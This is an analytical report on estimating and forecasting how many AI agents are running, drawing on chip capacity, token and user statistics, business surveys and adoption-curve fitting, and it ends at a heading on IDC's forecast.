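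The 4.6-fold rate is a poor basis for extrapolation because it reflects the change from Hopper to Blackwell, and the next step is smaller. Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200 scores about 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, and if sales keep growing at that rate, growth of the whole stock will slow towards 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's May model projected 3.4-fold growth a year for all three lengths of request, on the reasoning that long-run growth is limited by whichever grows more slowly, arithmetic (3.4-fold a year) or memory bandwidth (4.1-fold). Both methods suggest growth of a little over threefold a year.

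The index estimates potential capacity, and real systems fall short of it. In a test with Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, a GB300 achieved about half the throughput that the index's model had predicted. If every chip fell short by half, the number of agents would halve but the growth rate would stay the same. The test covered only one model on one chip, however, so the shortfall on other chips is uncertain. Older chips may come closer to their predicted throughput because programmers have had longer to tune software for them. If they do, actual capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

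### The October 2026 estimate

The most direct forecast is Li's report, which concludes that the chips that makers will ship from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists the three inputs as the supply of high-bandwidth memory, serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour. Li and Bye (2026) summarise the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* and define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

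The calculation starts with memory because the supply of HBM limits chip production, as Dean also argued. The shortage will probably continue. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, one of the main producers, expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

Li projected HBM shipments for the three years and converted them into GB300-equivalents, the number of GB300 chips that could be built with that much memory. Shipments are hard to project because few memory makers publish them in gigabytes. For 2025, Epoch AI measured HBM supply in dollars, starting from Micron's estimates that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI noted that HBM prices spiked in early 2026, so spending since then is a worse guide to how much memory was sold.

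The last step multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each can run. Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose performance anyone can test. At AgentPerf's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, that would take about 33 million GB300-equivalents. This is plausible, because makers will sell the equivalent of about 46 million GB200s in 2025–2027 if chip sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year.

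On the same assumption, a GB300 runs only about one to five agents with a frontier model. Outsiders can't run a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 on their own racks to measure this, which is presumably why the method needs the cost of an agent-hour. If an hour with one model costs 20 times as much as an hour with another, it probably uses about 20 times as much hardware. This inference becomes less accurate the more developers' profit margins differ. A company that keeps half its price as profit will appear to need twice as many chips as it does.

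Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports results for five models, ranging from 30–60 million agents with Claude Fable 5 to 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hardware is the same for both, so almost all of the difference comes from the choice of model. Uncertainty about the hardware would have to be very large to matter as much.

### From nonstop hours to full-time jobs

A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40 of them, so one agent that never stops works as many hours as 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees. Li and Bye use this ratio to express the agents as a workforce:

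| Models the chips run | Concurrent agents | Full-time employees working the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, low end | 33 million | 139 million |
| Frontier models, high end | 171 million | 718 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the low end exceeds their combined hours. But this comparison leaves out how much gets done in each hour. Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people, and that the quality of their work varies.

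Epoch AI equates an hour of human work on software tasks with 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an agent writing 35 tokens a second would need between 48 minutes and eight hours to do what a person does in one hour. The agents that match the hours of 139 million employees at the low end could therefore do the work of as few as 17 million, and those that match 718 million at the high end could do the work of as many as 900 million. Agents that write faster would do more in each hour, but the SemiAnalysis tests show that a chip can run fewer of them at once.

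### What would have to be true

These figures are upper limits that hold only under stated conditions, and neither Li and Bye nor Stewart attaches a probability to the range. One condition is that every chip runs agents, although companies also need chips for training, advertising and other work. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assume that 20% of the computing power goes to inference that customers pay for, an assumption they consider conservative. At 20%, the chips would run 7 to 34 million frontier agents, though customers might not pay for that many.

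The estimate also counts chips as soon as their memory ships. Epoch AI warns that some chips may never go into service, and Li and Bye say delays in building data centres could hold up the rest. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and installation takes one to two quarters, between a fifth and two fifths of the chips shipped in 2025–2027 will not be running at the end of 2027. Applying both this reduction and the 20% share lowers the number of frontier agents to between 4 and 27 million. The estimate leaves out chips sold before 2025, which would add a little.

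Nonstop running is the least realistic condition for agents that work alongside people. An agent that asks its user a question at six in the evening may wait until morning for the answer. Providers can fill some of the quiet hours with less urgent work, such as overnight tests of a company's software, and Anthropic already offers incentives to use its models outside peak hours. The number of agents running at the busiest moment would be closer to the published figures than the weekly average would be.

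The figures could also be too low, because they assume the models of October 2026, and models of a given quality are becoming cheaper to run. Stewart cites research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, which found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If that continued for the five quarters to the end of 2027, the cost would fall 24-fold. If the number of agents rose by the same factor, the 30–60 million that could run on Claude Fable 5 would become 700 million to 1.4 billion agents of the same quality. The true gain would probably be smaller, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips and lower profit margins, neither of which lets a given chip run more agents.

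Developers may also use the hardware they save for larger models, longer sessions or faster output instead of more agents. Coding sessions have already grown far beyond the 8,000 tokens of a standard request. If customers keep choosing the best model available, the number of agents will stay closer to the frontier range even as cheaper models improve, but it could approach the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro if they settle for a model that is good enough.

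## What usage records and surveys show

Li and Bye estimate that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents if customers wanted that many. Evidence of actual use comes from AI companies, which publish user and token figures, and from statistical offices, pollsters and consultancies, which survey firms or workers about what they use. Hardly anyone publishes a count of running agents, so forecasters have to infer it.

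### Users

OpenAI has published weekly user numbers for ChatGPT since 2023. A weekly user is strictly an account, rather than a person, that used ChatGPT at least once in a week. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the company's announcements of 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. The number grew 3.2-fold in the year to October 2025 and 1.5-fold the following year.

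Growth was uneven within that last year. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) cites internal data that put ChatGPT just short of 1 billion weekly users in late July. OpenAI had meant to reach 1 billion by the end of 2025. ChatGPT then gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to an OpenAI product manager whom Kantrowitz interviewed for *OpenAI*. *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026) gives the company's December figure as still "more than 1.2 billion". Growth may have slowed again, or OpenAI may be waiting to announce the next round number. Companies choose when to publish, so a growth rate calculated from two announcements depends partly on their timing.

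The unit can also change between announcements. In June 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1 billion *monthly* users, and at the end of August ChatGPT passed 1 billion *weekly* users. A forecaster who put both numbers in one series would see no growth over the summer. The groups counted as paying users can change too. In February OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, more than 9 million paying business users. The 100 million it announced in December covers both groups, so the total grew about 1.7-fold rather than doubling.

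Google's count of monthly Gemini app users rose from 650 million to more than 1 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. This can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts.

User numbers are a poor guide to how much AI people use. Rijo cites the measurement firm Comscore, which found that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while its weekly users were still increasing. Comscore did not disclose its sample sizes or margins of error. Revenue per customer shows a stronger contrast between companies. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November and earned $17 billion in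 its latest quarter, or about $425 per customer. OpenAI earns about $10 billion a quarter, or at most $100 per paying customer. Anthropic's customers probably each use far more computing power, though prices may explain some of the difference in revenue.

### Tokens

Token counts are closer to the amount of work the chips do. Google has the longest public series. According to its *I/O 2026* (2026), the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total grew 49-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. It covers all of Google's products, including the summaries that appear above search results whether or not users ask for them.

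Google separately reports how many tokens customers process by connecting their own software to its models. The rate was 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 (Google, 2025), more than 16 billion according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and nearly 32 billion by the third quarter of 2026. According to the venture-capital firm a16z, OpenAI's equivalent service averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, or about 6 billion a minute, which was similar to Google's rate at the time.

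Epoch AI uses an estimate by the research group Exponential View that providers worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, four times Google's total. Researchers can examine only a small fraction of this traffic in detail. Much of what is known about the length of requests comes from the records of OpenRouter, which was handling just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, well under 1% of Exponential View's total. Its customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models, so their habits may differ from those of ChatGPT's users.

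| Series | Start | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion | 1.5-fold |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million (third quarter 2025) | over 1 billion | 1.5-fold |
| Google, customers' own software, tokens a minute | 7 billion (third quarter 2025) | nearly 32 billion | 4.6-fold |
| Google, all products, tokens a month | 480 trillion (May 2025) | over 3.2 quadrillion | 6.7-fold |
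| All providers (Exponential View) | not stated | about 40 quadrillion a quarter | about 10-fold |

Token use is growing much faster than the number of users, so the average user must be using several times as many tokens as a year ago. AI may not be doing several times as much for each user, though, because a count of tokens "processed" probably includes the text that agents resend at every turn. If each turn adds *k* tokens to the session, the model has processed *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* turns. A session of 100 turns that adds 1,000 tokens each time contains 100,000 tokens of text but counts as about 5 million. At 200 turns it counts as about 20 million. Doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples its token count, so part of the recent growth could come from longer sessions.

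Token counts also include tokens from all models equally, so one from a small model that summarises a search result counts as much as one from the largest model, which may need many times the hardware. Epoch AI could not establish whether small or large models account for most of the growth.

Most published totals combine the tokens models read with those they write, so anyone estimating the number of running agents has to separate them. Exponential View's total of 5 billion tokens a second would include about 560 million output tokens at Epoch AI's ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, or about 190 million at the 25-to-1 ratio Epoch AI uses for coding agents. The first figure is more plausible for the world as a whole, because Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI alone produced 19 trillion output tokens a day in autumn 2025, or about 220 million a second, which exceeds the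 second figure.

### Demand inferred from heavy users

Published totals show what providers served. Epoch AI tried to estimate what people would use by extending the habits of Meta's staff and Apple's engineers to the world's programmers, which gave a range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

Both ends of the range depend on how Epoch AI separated output from input. Meta's total is about 24 million tokens a day per employee, and Epoch AI assumed that 25 of every 26 were input, leaving roughly 1 million of output. It converted Apple's $300 daily allowance to tokens at Moonshot's prices for Kimi K2.6, with input taking about two thirds of the money. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, the same allowance buys 5 million output tokens, a fifth as many as at Kimi K2.6's prices.

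Several other assumptions also affect the answer:

- Estimates of the number of software engineers run from 20 to 50 million. Applying both ends widens the result to between 110 million and 6.8 billion tokens a second.
- If Meta's staff sent eight input tokens for each output token instead of 25, their output would be 2.6 million tokens a day each, and the low end would nearly triple.
- Meta's total covers all its employees. If engineers account for most of the tokens, each engineer uses more than the average.
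- The share of engineers who use AI daily comes from a survey in mid-2025, while the spending and token figures are from 2026.

Judging by the measured totals, actual use seems nearer the low end. If the world's models produced 560 million tokens a second in early 2026, the low end for software engineers alone is more than a third of that total, and the high end is seven times it.

Epoch AI's growth estimate of around 10-fold a year is also on the high side. It is based on totals from Google and Exponential View, but Google's own totals grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, down from 49-fold the year before, and tokens from its customers' software grew 4.6-fold in the year to September. Growth usually slows in this way when a series starts from a small base. A forecaster extending the trend should use the recent rate or a lower one, which would still be above the 3.4-fold yearly growth that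 Epoch AI projects for capacity. Some of the growth in token use comes from customers doing more as each token gets cheaper.

### Surveys of firms and workers

Surveys measure adoption among people and firms that don't publish usage figures. The best-known official series is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions a large sample of American employers every two weeks. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, including work such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share rose to about 18%. Nearly all of that jump came from the new wording, so anyone fitting a growth curve has to treat the two parts of the series separately.

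The Census figure also gives a small business the same weight as a large one. If an economy had 99 shops with five employees each and one bank with 10,000, and only the bank used AI, the adoption rate would be 1% of firms, even though the bank employed 95% of the workers. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the share of American workers whose employer uses AI is higher than 18%. Neither number gives the share of employees who use it themselves.

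Consultancies and AI companies ask about agents directly and get much higher shares. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. One respondent answers for the whole company, which may be scaling agents in only one department. A survey published by Anthropic, which sells agents, found that 57% of organisations used them for multi-stage work, but only 16% had them running cross-team processes. Both surveys count organisations, so a company with three agents counts the same as one with 30,000.

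In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 1,747 American adults (Ipsos, 2026). Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) analyses the answers of the 1,106 who had jobs. The survey listed ten common office tasks and asked, for each one, whether AI now did all or nearly all of any work that the respondent or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one task. Analysing data was the most common, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7%.

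The sampling error on the 20% is about two percentage points either way, or slightly more after weighting. The wording adds more uncertainty. Because the question covers the respondent's team, ten colleagues could all say yes about one report that a contractor used to write, and the article's title would describe each of them as having delegated a task. The poll also doesn't measure how much work moved. A person who once paid a translator for a single letter counts the same as a manager who replaced a department's bookkeeping.

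Other answers in the same poll suggest that most workers still use AI as an assistant. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that task, but it did most or all of the work for only 10%. That share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks. Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

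An earlier poll by the same two organisations, in March, produced a figure easily confused with the July one. Epoch AI reported that half of American adults had used AI in the past week, and that half of the employed users used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. If employed adults were about as likely as other adults to have used AI, roughly a quarter of workers were using it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The Pew Research Center had reported in October 2025 that about one in five workers used AI in their jobs.

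| Survey | Who answers | What a "yes" means | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | US employers | The business used AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | US employers | The business used AI in any function | about 18% |
| McKinsey | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | The company is scaling agents | 40% |
| Anthropic | Organisations | Agents handle work with several stages | 57% |
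| Epoch AI and Ipsos, March 2026 | US adults | The person used AI in the past week | 50% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, July 2026 | Employed US adults | AI took over a task that the person or their team used to give to someone else | 20% |

These shares don't contradict one another, because they come from different populations and different questions. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) keeps official and consultancy surveys in separate series for this reason. A forecaster who needs an adoption rate should choose the survey whose population matches the one in the forecast. Multiplying the Census rate by the number of American workers, for example, would apply a share of firms to a count of people.

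### Counting agents directly

Software companies count the agents that customers create. The largest such number is Microsoft's, over 50 million in Agent 365. Such counts can rise without anyone doing more with AI. OpenAI, for example, introduced assistants called "dots" in September 2026. A dot watches its owner's email and calendar, points out things they may have missed, and uses its own cloud computer to browse websites. By December OpenAI offered dots on its $20-a-month plan and had turned them on by default in enterprise customers' workspaces. It hasn't published how many exist. If every paying customer had one, there would be more than 100 million, including those that nobody had given a task.

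At any given moment, most of the dots that Mediasat describes as always on must be waiting for an event, such as a new email. If 100 million dots wrote continuously at 35 tokens a second, they would produce 3.5 billion tokens a second, about six times the estimated output of all the world's models in early 2026.

The number of agents that exist, the number in use and the number running at once are linked by how long each agent runs:

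Average number running = agents used in a week × hours each runs per week ÷ 168

Microsoft's count of 50 million agents, combined with invented activity figures, can illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose customers use one in five of these agents in a given week, and each of those runs for one hour in total. Then 10 million agents are active that week, but on average only about 60,000 are running at any moment. If all the work happens in the same 40 office hours, the average during those hours is 250,000. Agents that run overnight would raise the weekly average.

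Two AI developers have published enough to show how many agents run inside their own companies. Anthropic has stated that about 30,000 run at once on its main internal platform. OpenAI reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day a researcher worked, which implies about one running agent per researcher, averaged over the day and night. Staff at both companies have early access to the best models and don't pay market prices, so these figures indicate heavy use rather than use at the average company.

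Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents may be an average or a busy-hour count, and the two could differ severalfold if most agents work while staff are at their desks. The figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and all customers' agents. If each GB300 can run one to five agents on a frontier model, the 30,000 agents would occupy 6,000 to 30,000 GB300s, a small part of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

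Researchers without access to company records look for public traces of agents. Some search code repositories for changes signed by a coding tool or for settings files that developers write for one. These searches count projects or code changes, which can show how quickly agents are spreading among programmers but not how many agents there are. One agent can make hundreds of changes, and a project can have hundreds of agents working on it. The searches also miss private repositories, where companies keep most of their code, and changes whose signatures developers have removed.

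Other researchers publish indexes of agent products, with details such as each product's maker and capabilities. These indexes list dozens of products, and Claude Code gets one entry no matter how many sessions are running. They are useful to a regulator who wants to know which companies to contact, but they don't help estimate how many agents are in use.

Nobody publishes a count of the agents running worldwide. The companies that serve the models could count those on their own systems, but they would have to agree on when a session starts and ends, and whether an agent waiting for a test to finish counts as running. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that comparable data on the tasks people delegate to AI are not yet available globally.

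Token totals allow a rough estimate of how many sessions run at once. If all providers together wrote about 560 million tokens a second in early 2026, and each session wrote 35 tokens a second, then about 16 million sessions were writing at any moment. Many of these were chatbots answering a single question or models summarising search results, so fewer were agents in the stricter sense. Counting agents that had paused while a tool ran would raise the number of agents. The estimate also depends on the ratio of input to output tokens, and falls to about 5 million if that ratio is 25 to 1.

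## Fitting adoption curves

A survey measures adoption at one date. To forecast the rate in 2030, a forecaster can fit an S-shaped curve to the survey results so far and extend it. This assumes that adoption rises slowly at first, faster in the middle, and slowly again as it nears a ceiling. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026), a paper on boom-and-bust cycles in new technology, found only a few quantitative models of this kind for AI, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from other technologies.

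### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, and e is the constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the initial growth rate. The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at t₀ it is half of r.

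The economist Zvi Griliches made this curve a standard tool. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted one to the use of hybrid seed in each American state and crop district, which reduced the differences between areas to three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. The curves reproduced at least 98% of the variation in the data, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Hybrid corn*. Griliches (1960) did not find the S-shape very surprising, and thought the interesting question was why the three numbers differed between areas. He later described time in his curve as "essentially exogenous". Adoption rises over time, and the formula has no term for the product's price or quality.

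Edwin Mansfield, in *Technical change and the rate of imitation* (1961), gave the curve a mechanism. A firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors do. Frank Bass, in *A new product growth model for consumer durables* (1969), added buyers who need no example to follow:

New adopters per period = (p + q × N/K) × (K − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far and K is the number who eventually will. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance that a remaining person adopts in a given period without any influence from others. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance rises as others adopt. Suppose K is 1,000, N is 100, p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. Each of the 900 remaining people then has a 5% chance of adopting, which gives 45 new adopters. The total after time t since launch is:

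N(t) = K × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q. The two models often give nearly the same forecast, so choosing between them usually matters less than choosing the ceiling.

### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Long before t₀, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the logistic formula hardly matters:

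A(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K × e^(−r × t₀)) × e^(rt)

Well before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling K and growth rate r is approximately the exponential [K e^(−r t₀)] e^(rt). K and t₀ appear only inside the bracket, and many pairs of values give the same bracket. If r is 0.5 a year, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 1.4 years later leaves this exponential unchanged.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential by a fraction A/K, where A is current adoption and K is the ceiling. At 2% adoption, it is 5% below if the ceiling is 40% and 2.5% below if the ceiling is 80%. The logistic curves for these two ceilings differ by about 0.05 percentage points, far less than the error of a typical business survey.

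*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to an early-stage market for home solar panels and then predicted quarters that it had left out of the fit. The predictions missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the study's preferred model, which simulates individual households' decisions. The paper attributes the Bass model's error to the S-shape not having appeared yet in the data.

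*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) used installation records through May 2024, more than a year past the estimated midpoint. Its estimate of p was consistent with zero, so the logistic and Bass curves fitted equally well. The estimated ceiling was 118,600 installations, only 6% more than the 112,086 that already existed, so little growth was left to forecast by the time the ceiling could be estimated. Even this estimate may be too low, because the end of a temporary boom flattens the curve in the same way as a market nearing saturation.

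### Three ceilings through two Census readings

About 18% of American businesses used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, on the Census Bureau's broader question. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so a forecaster can draw one through these two readings for any ceiling above 22%.

The calculation is easier with the formula rearranged:

A / (K − A) = e^(r(t − t₀))

The left side is the ratio of businesses that have adopted to businesses that will adopt later. On a logistic curve, it grows by the same factor in every equal period. July 2026 is eight months after November 2025, and July 2030 is six eight-month periods after that. With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio rises from 18/42 = 0.429 to 22/38 = 0.579 in the first period, a factor of 1.351. Six more periods give 0.579 × 1.351^6 = 3.52, which converts back to an adoption rate of 60 × 3.52 / 4.52 = 46.7%.

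| Ceiling | Ratio, November 2025 | Ratio, July 2026 | Growth factor | Ratio, July 2030 | Adoption, July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.833 | 104 | 29.7% |
| 60% | 0.429 | 0.579 | 1.351 | 3.52 | 46.7% |
| 95% | 0.234 | 0.301 | 1.289 | 1.38 | 55.1% |

All three curves fit both readings exactly, and they take a long time to separate:

| Ceiling | October 2026 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
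|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.3% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| 60% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| 95% | 23.7% | 29.1% | 37.3% |

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a health-care AI consultant, lists later Census figures for all US employers, which can be used to check the first column. The share using AI was 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, about a percentage point above every curve. This does little to determine the ceiling, because the three curves differ by only 0.4 points in October and the survey's noise is larger than that. For example, the reading fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February, then recovered.

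The new reading changes the forecasts a great deal. A fit through the unrounded figures of 17.3% for November 2025 and 24.6% for October 2026 gives 53% in July 2030 with the 60% ceiling and 67% with the 95% ceiling. Most of the change comes from replacing the July reading with one taken ten weeks later, and less than a third comes from using unrounded figures.

For short horizons, a forecaster can use firms' own plans instead of a curve. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. About 9% expected to at the beginning of 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with that. Respondents to the survey's AI supplement from November 2025 to January 2026 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and adoption was 21.8% in late July. The next set of plans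 was too low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. Adoption had reached 25% by 1 November.

### One firm's tool over 78 weeks

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, compared several curves on real usage of an AI tool. An unnamed Fortune 500 company had given a document-analysis tool to 1,200 employees, and the data are 40 observations of weekly active users over 78 weeks. Their own curve has two components:

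A(t) = N₀ × e^(−αt) + U × (1 − e^(−βt))

The first term represents people who try the tool because it is new and then stop using it at rate α. The second represents people who find it useful, whose number grows at rate β towards a ceiling U. Unlike the logistic and Bass curves, this one can fall before it rises.

| Curve | Parameters | Typical error (RMSE) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-component | 4 | 0.41 | 156.2 |
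| Logistic with a temporary bump or dip | 6 | 0.73 | 168.7 |
| Logistic | 3 | 1.76 | 198.9 |
| Bass | 3 | 1.84 | 201.3 |

AIC penalises a curve for its errors and for each extra parameter, so a lower score is better. The two-component curve does better on both measures. But usage at this company dipped after launch, and the logistic and Bass curves can only rise, so they were bound to fit worse.

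Alpay and Alpay measured all of these errors in-sample, on the same weeks they used to fit the curves. They would have learned more about forecasting by fitting the first 50 weeks and predicting the other 28. The company also changed the tool twice, building it into employees' normal software after six months and letting it carry out tasks by itself after twelve. The later growth may have come from those changes, which the formula leaves out.

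The published numbers are also inconsistent. With the paper's estimates of N₀ = 22.5, α = 0.045, U = 33.2 and β = 0.028, its formula for the low point gives a dip at week 5, and the curve falls only from 22.5 to 22.3. Alpay and Alpay report a dip at week 18.3, and rounding can't explain the difference. The errors and AIC scores don't match either. Under the AIC formula in the paper's code, errors of 0.41 for the two-component curve and 1.76 for the logistic curve would give an AIC gap of about 115 points, but the reported gap is 43.

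At most, the study is evidence that use of an AI tool can fall after launch. It covers only one company, so it can't establish how common that is. It also covers 1,200 employees whose employer chose the tool, rather than businesses deciding whether to buy one.

### A test on industrial robots

Industrial robots are a better test because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the number installed in factories each year, an estimate of the working stock, and forecasts of both.

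In *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018), IFR expected annual sales of industrial robots to exceed 600,000 in 2021. Sales first passed that level in 2025, when factories installed 603,000, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026) gives 542,000 installations for 2024, and Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025) quotes IFR's president saying that this was 2% below the record, set in 2022. The 2021 figure must therefore have been below about 553,000, which makes the three-year forecast at least 8% too high. A forecast made one year ahead was closer but too low, at 575,000 for 2025.

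IFR's forecasts rest partly on its knowledge of the industry, so its robot counts are a more direct test of the logistic curve. The working stock was 1,828,000 robots at the end of 2016, 4,664,000 in 2024 and almost 5.08 million in 2025. Only one logistic curve passes through all three points, and its ceiling is about 9.6 million. If the 2025 count were 30,000 (0.6%) higher, the ceiling would be 11.2 million. If it were 30,000 lower, the ceiling would be 8.5 million. So even with the stock at about half the estimated ceiling, an error of less than 1% in one count changes that estimate by more than 10%.

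The same curves agree much better over a few years. For 2029 they give 6.4, 6.6 and 6.9 million robots. The middle curve gives about 3.1 million for 2020, which suggests that IFR's 2017 forecast of a stock of 3,053,000 in that year was close. Forecasting the stock was easier than forecasting sales, because the robots already working in 2016 made up 60% of the predicted number. AI forecasters have less of this advantage. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, more than four fifths of the computing power sold by the end of 2027 will have been sold after 2025.

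IFR's latest forecast is higher than the logistic curves. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025 while the stock grew by about 416,000, so roughly 187,000 robots, or 4% of the stock, went out of use. If retirements continue at that rate, IFR's forecast implies a stock of about 7.1 million in 2029. The difference between installations and stock growth matters when applying the curves to AI, because replacement can keep sales rising after the stock starts to level off.

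### Why AI is harder to fit

A logistic curve assumes that the product stays the same while people adopt it. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, relaxed this assumption for new wheat varieties in the United States. Her model allowed the adoption ceiling to move, the technology to change, and farmers to stop using it, and it fitted the data better than a fixed logistic. AI products change faster than wheat varieties, and the number of potential adopters grows as models improve. For example, a business with no use for a chatbot in 2024 may, in 2027, want an agent that can do its bookkeeping.

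One way to handle this is to add several curves together. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a single-author paper on how far firms have changed through AI, uses three curves, for conventional machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI. Their ceilings are 4, 3.5 and 2.5 on a ten-point scale. The paper argues that a single fixed curve underestimates the ceiling because each wave of new capabilities raises it. This describes past technologies reasonably well, but forecasters still have to assume the ceilings of the later waves. With the paper's own parameters, those waves contribute almost nothing at first, so today's data contain almost no information about how large they will be.

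Use can also keep growing inside businesses that have already adopted AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the American businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions.

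A curve of adopters can be a misleading guide to how many AI systems will be deployed. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a survey by Goldman Sachs of small businesses that had taken part in the bank's training programme. The share using AI was 56% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. A logistic curve through these three readings has a ceiling of 90%, so adoption looks almost complete. But only 15% of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations, so the number of agents running per adopter could still grow many times over after the curve flattens.

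Changes in survey questions can look like changes in adoption. The Census Bureau reworded its survey in November 2025, and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. A forecaster who mistook that jump for one month's growth and fitted a curve with a 95% ceiling would predict adoption above 90% within eight months.

The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. The question now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The examples also changed, and now include data analysis, coding, and forecasting or pricing. Respondents might say yes more often because the examples remind them of something they use, or less often because they don't think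 of their software as superintelligent. The first two readings under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, against 24.6% just before. That rules out a jump like the one in 2025, but the survey's noise would hide an effect of a point or so, which is more than the October gap between curves with 30% and 95% ceilings.

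## Forecasts by analyst firms and expert panels

Fitting a growth curve requires a series of past counts, and none exists for AI agents. The most widely repeated forecasts of their number come instead from market-research firms, which publish a single figure for a future year. Academic and forecasting organisations ask expert panels for dates and probabilities, usually about what AI will be able to do rather than how much of it will be running.

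### IDC's 1.3 billion agents

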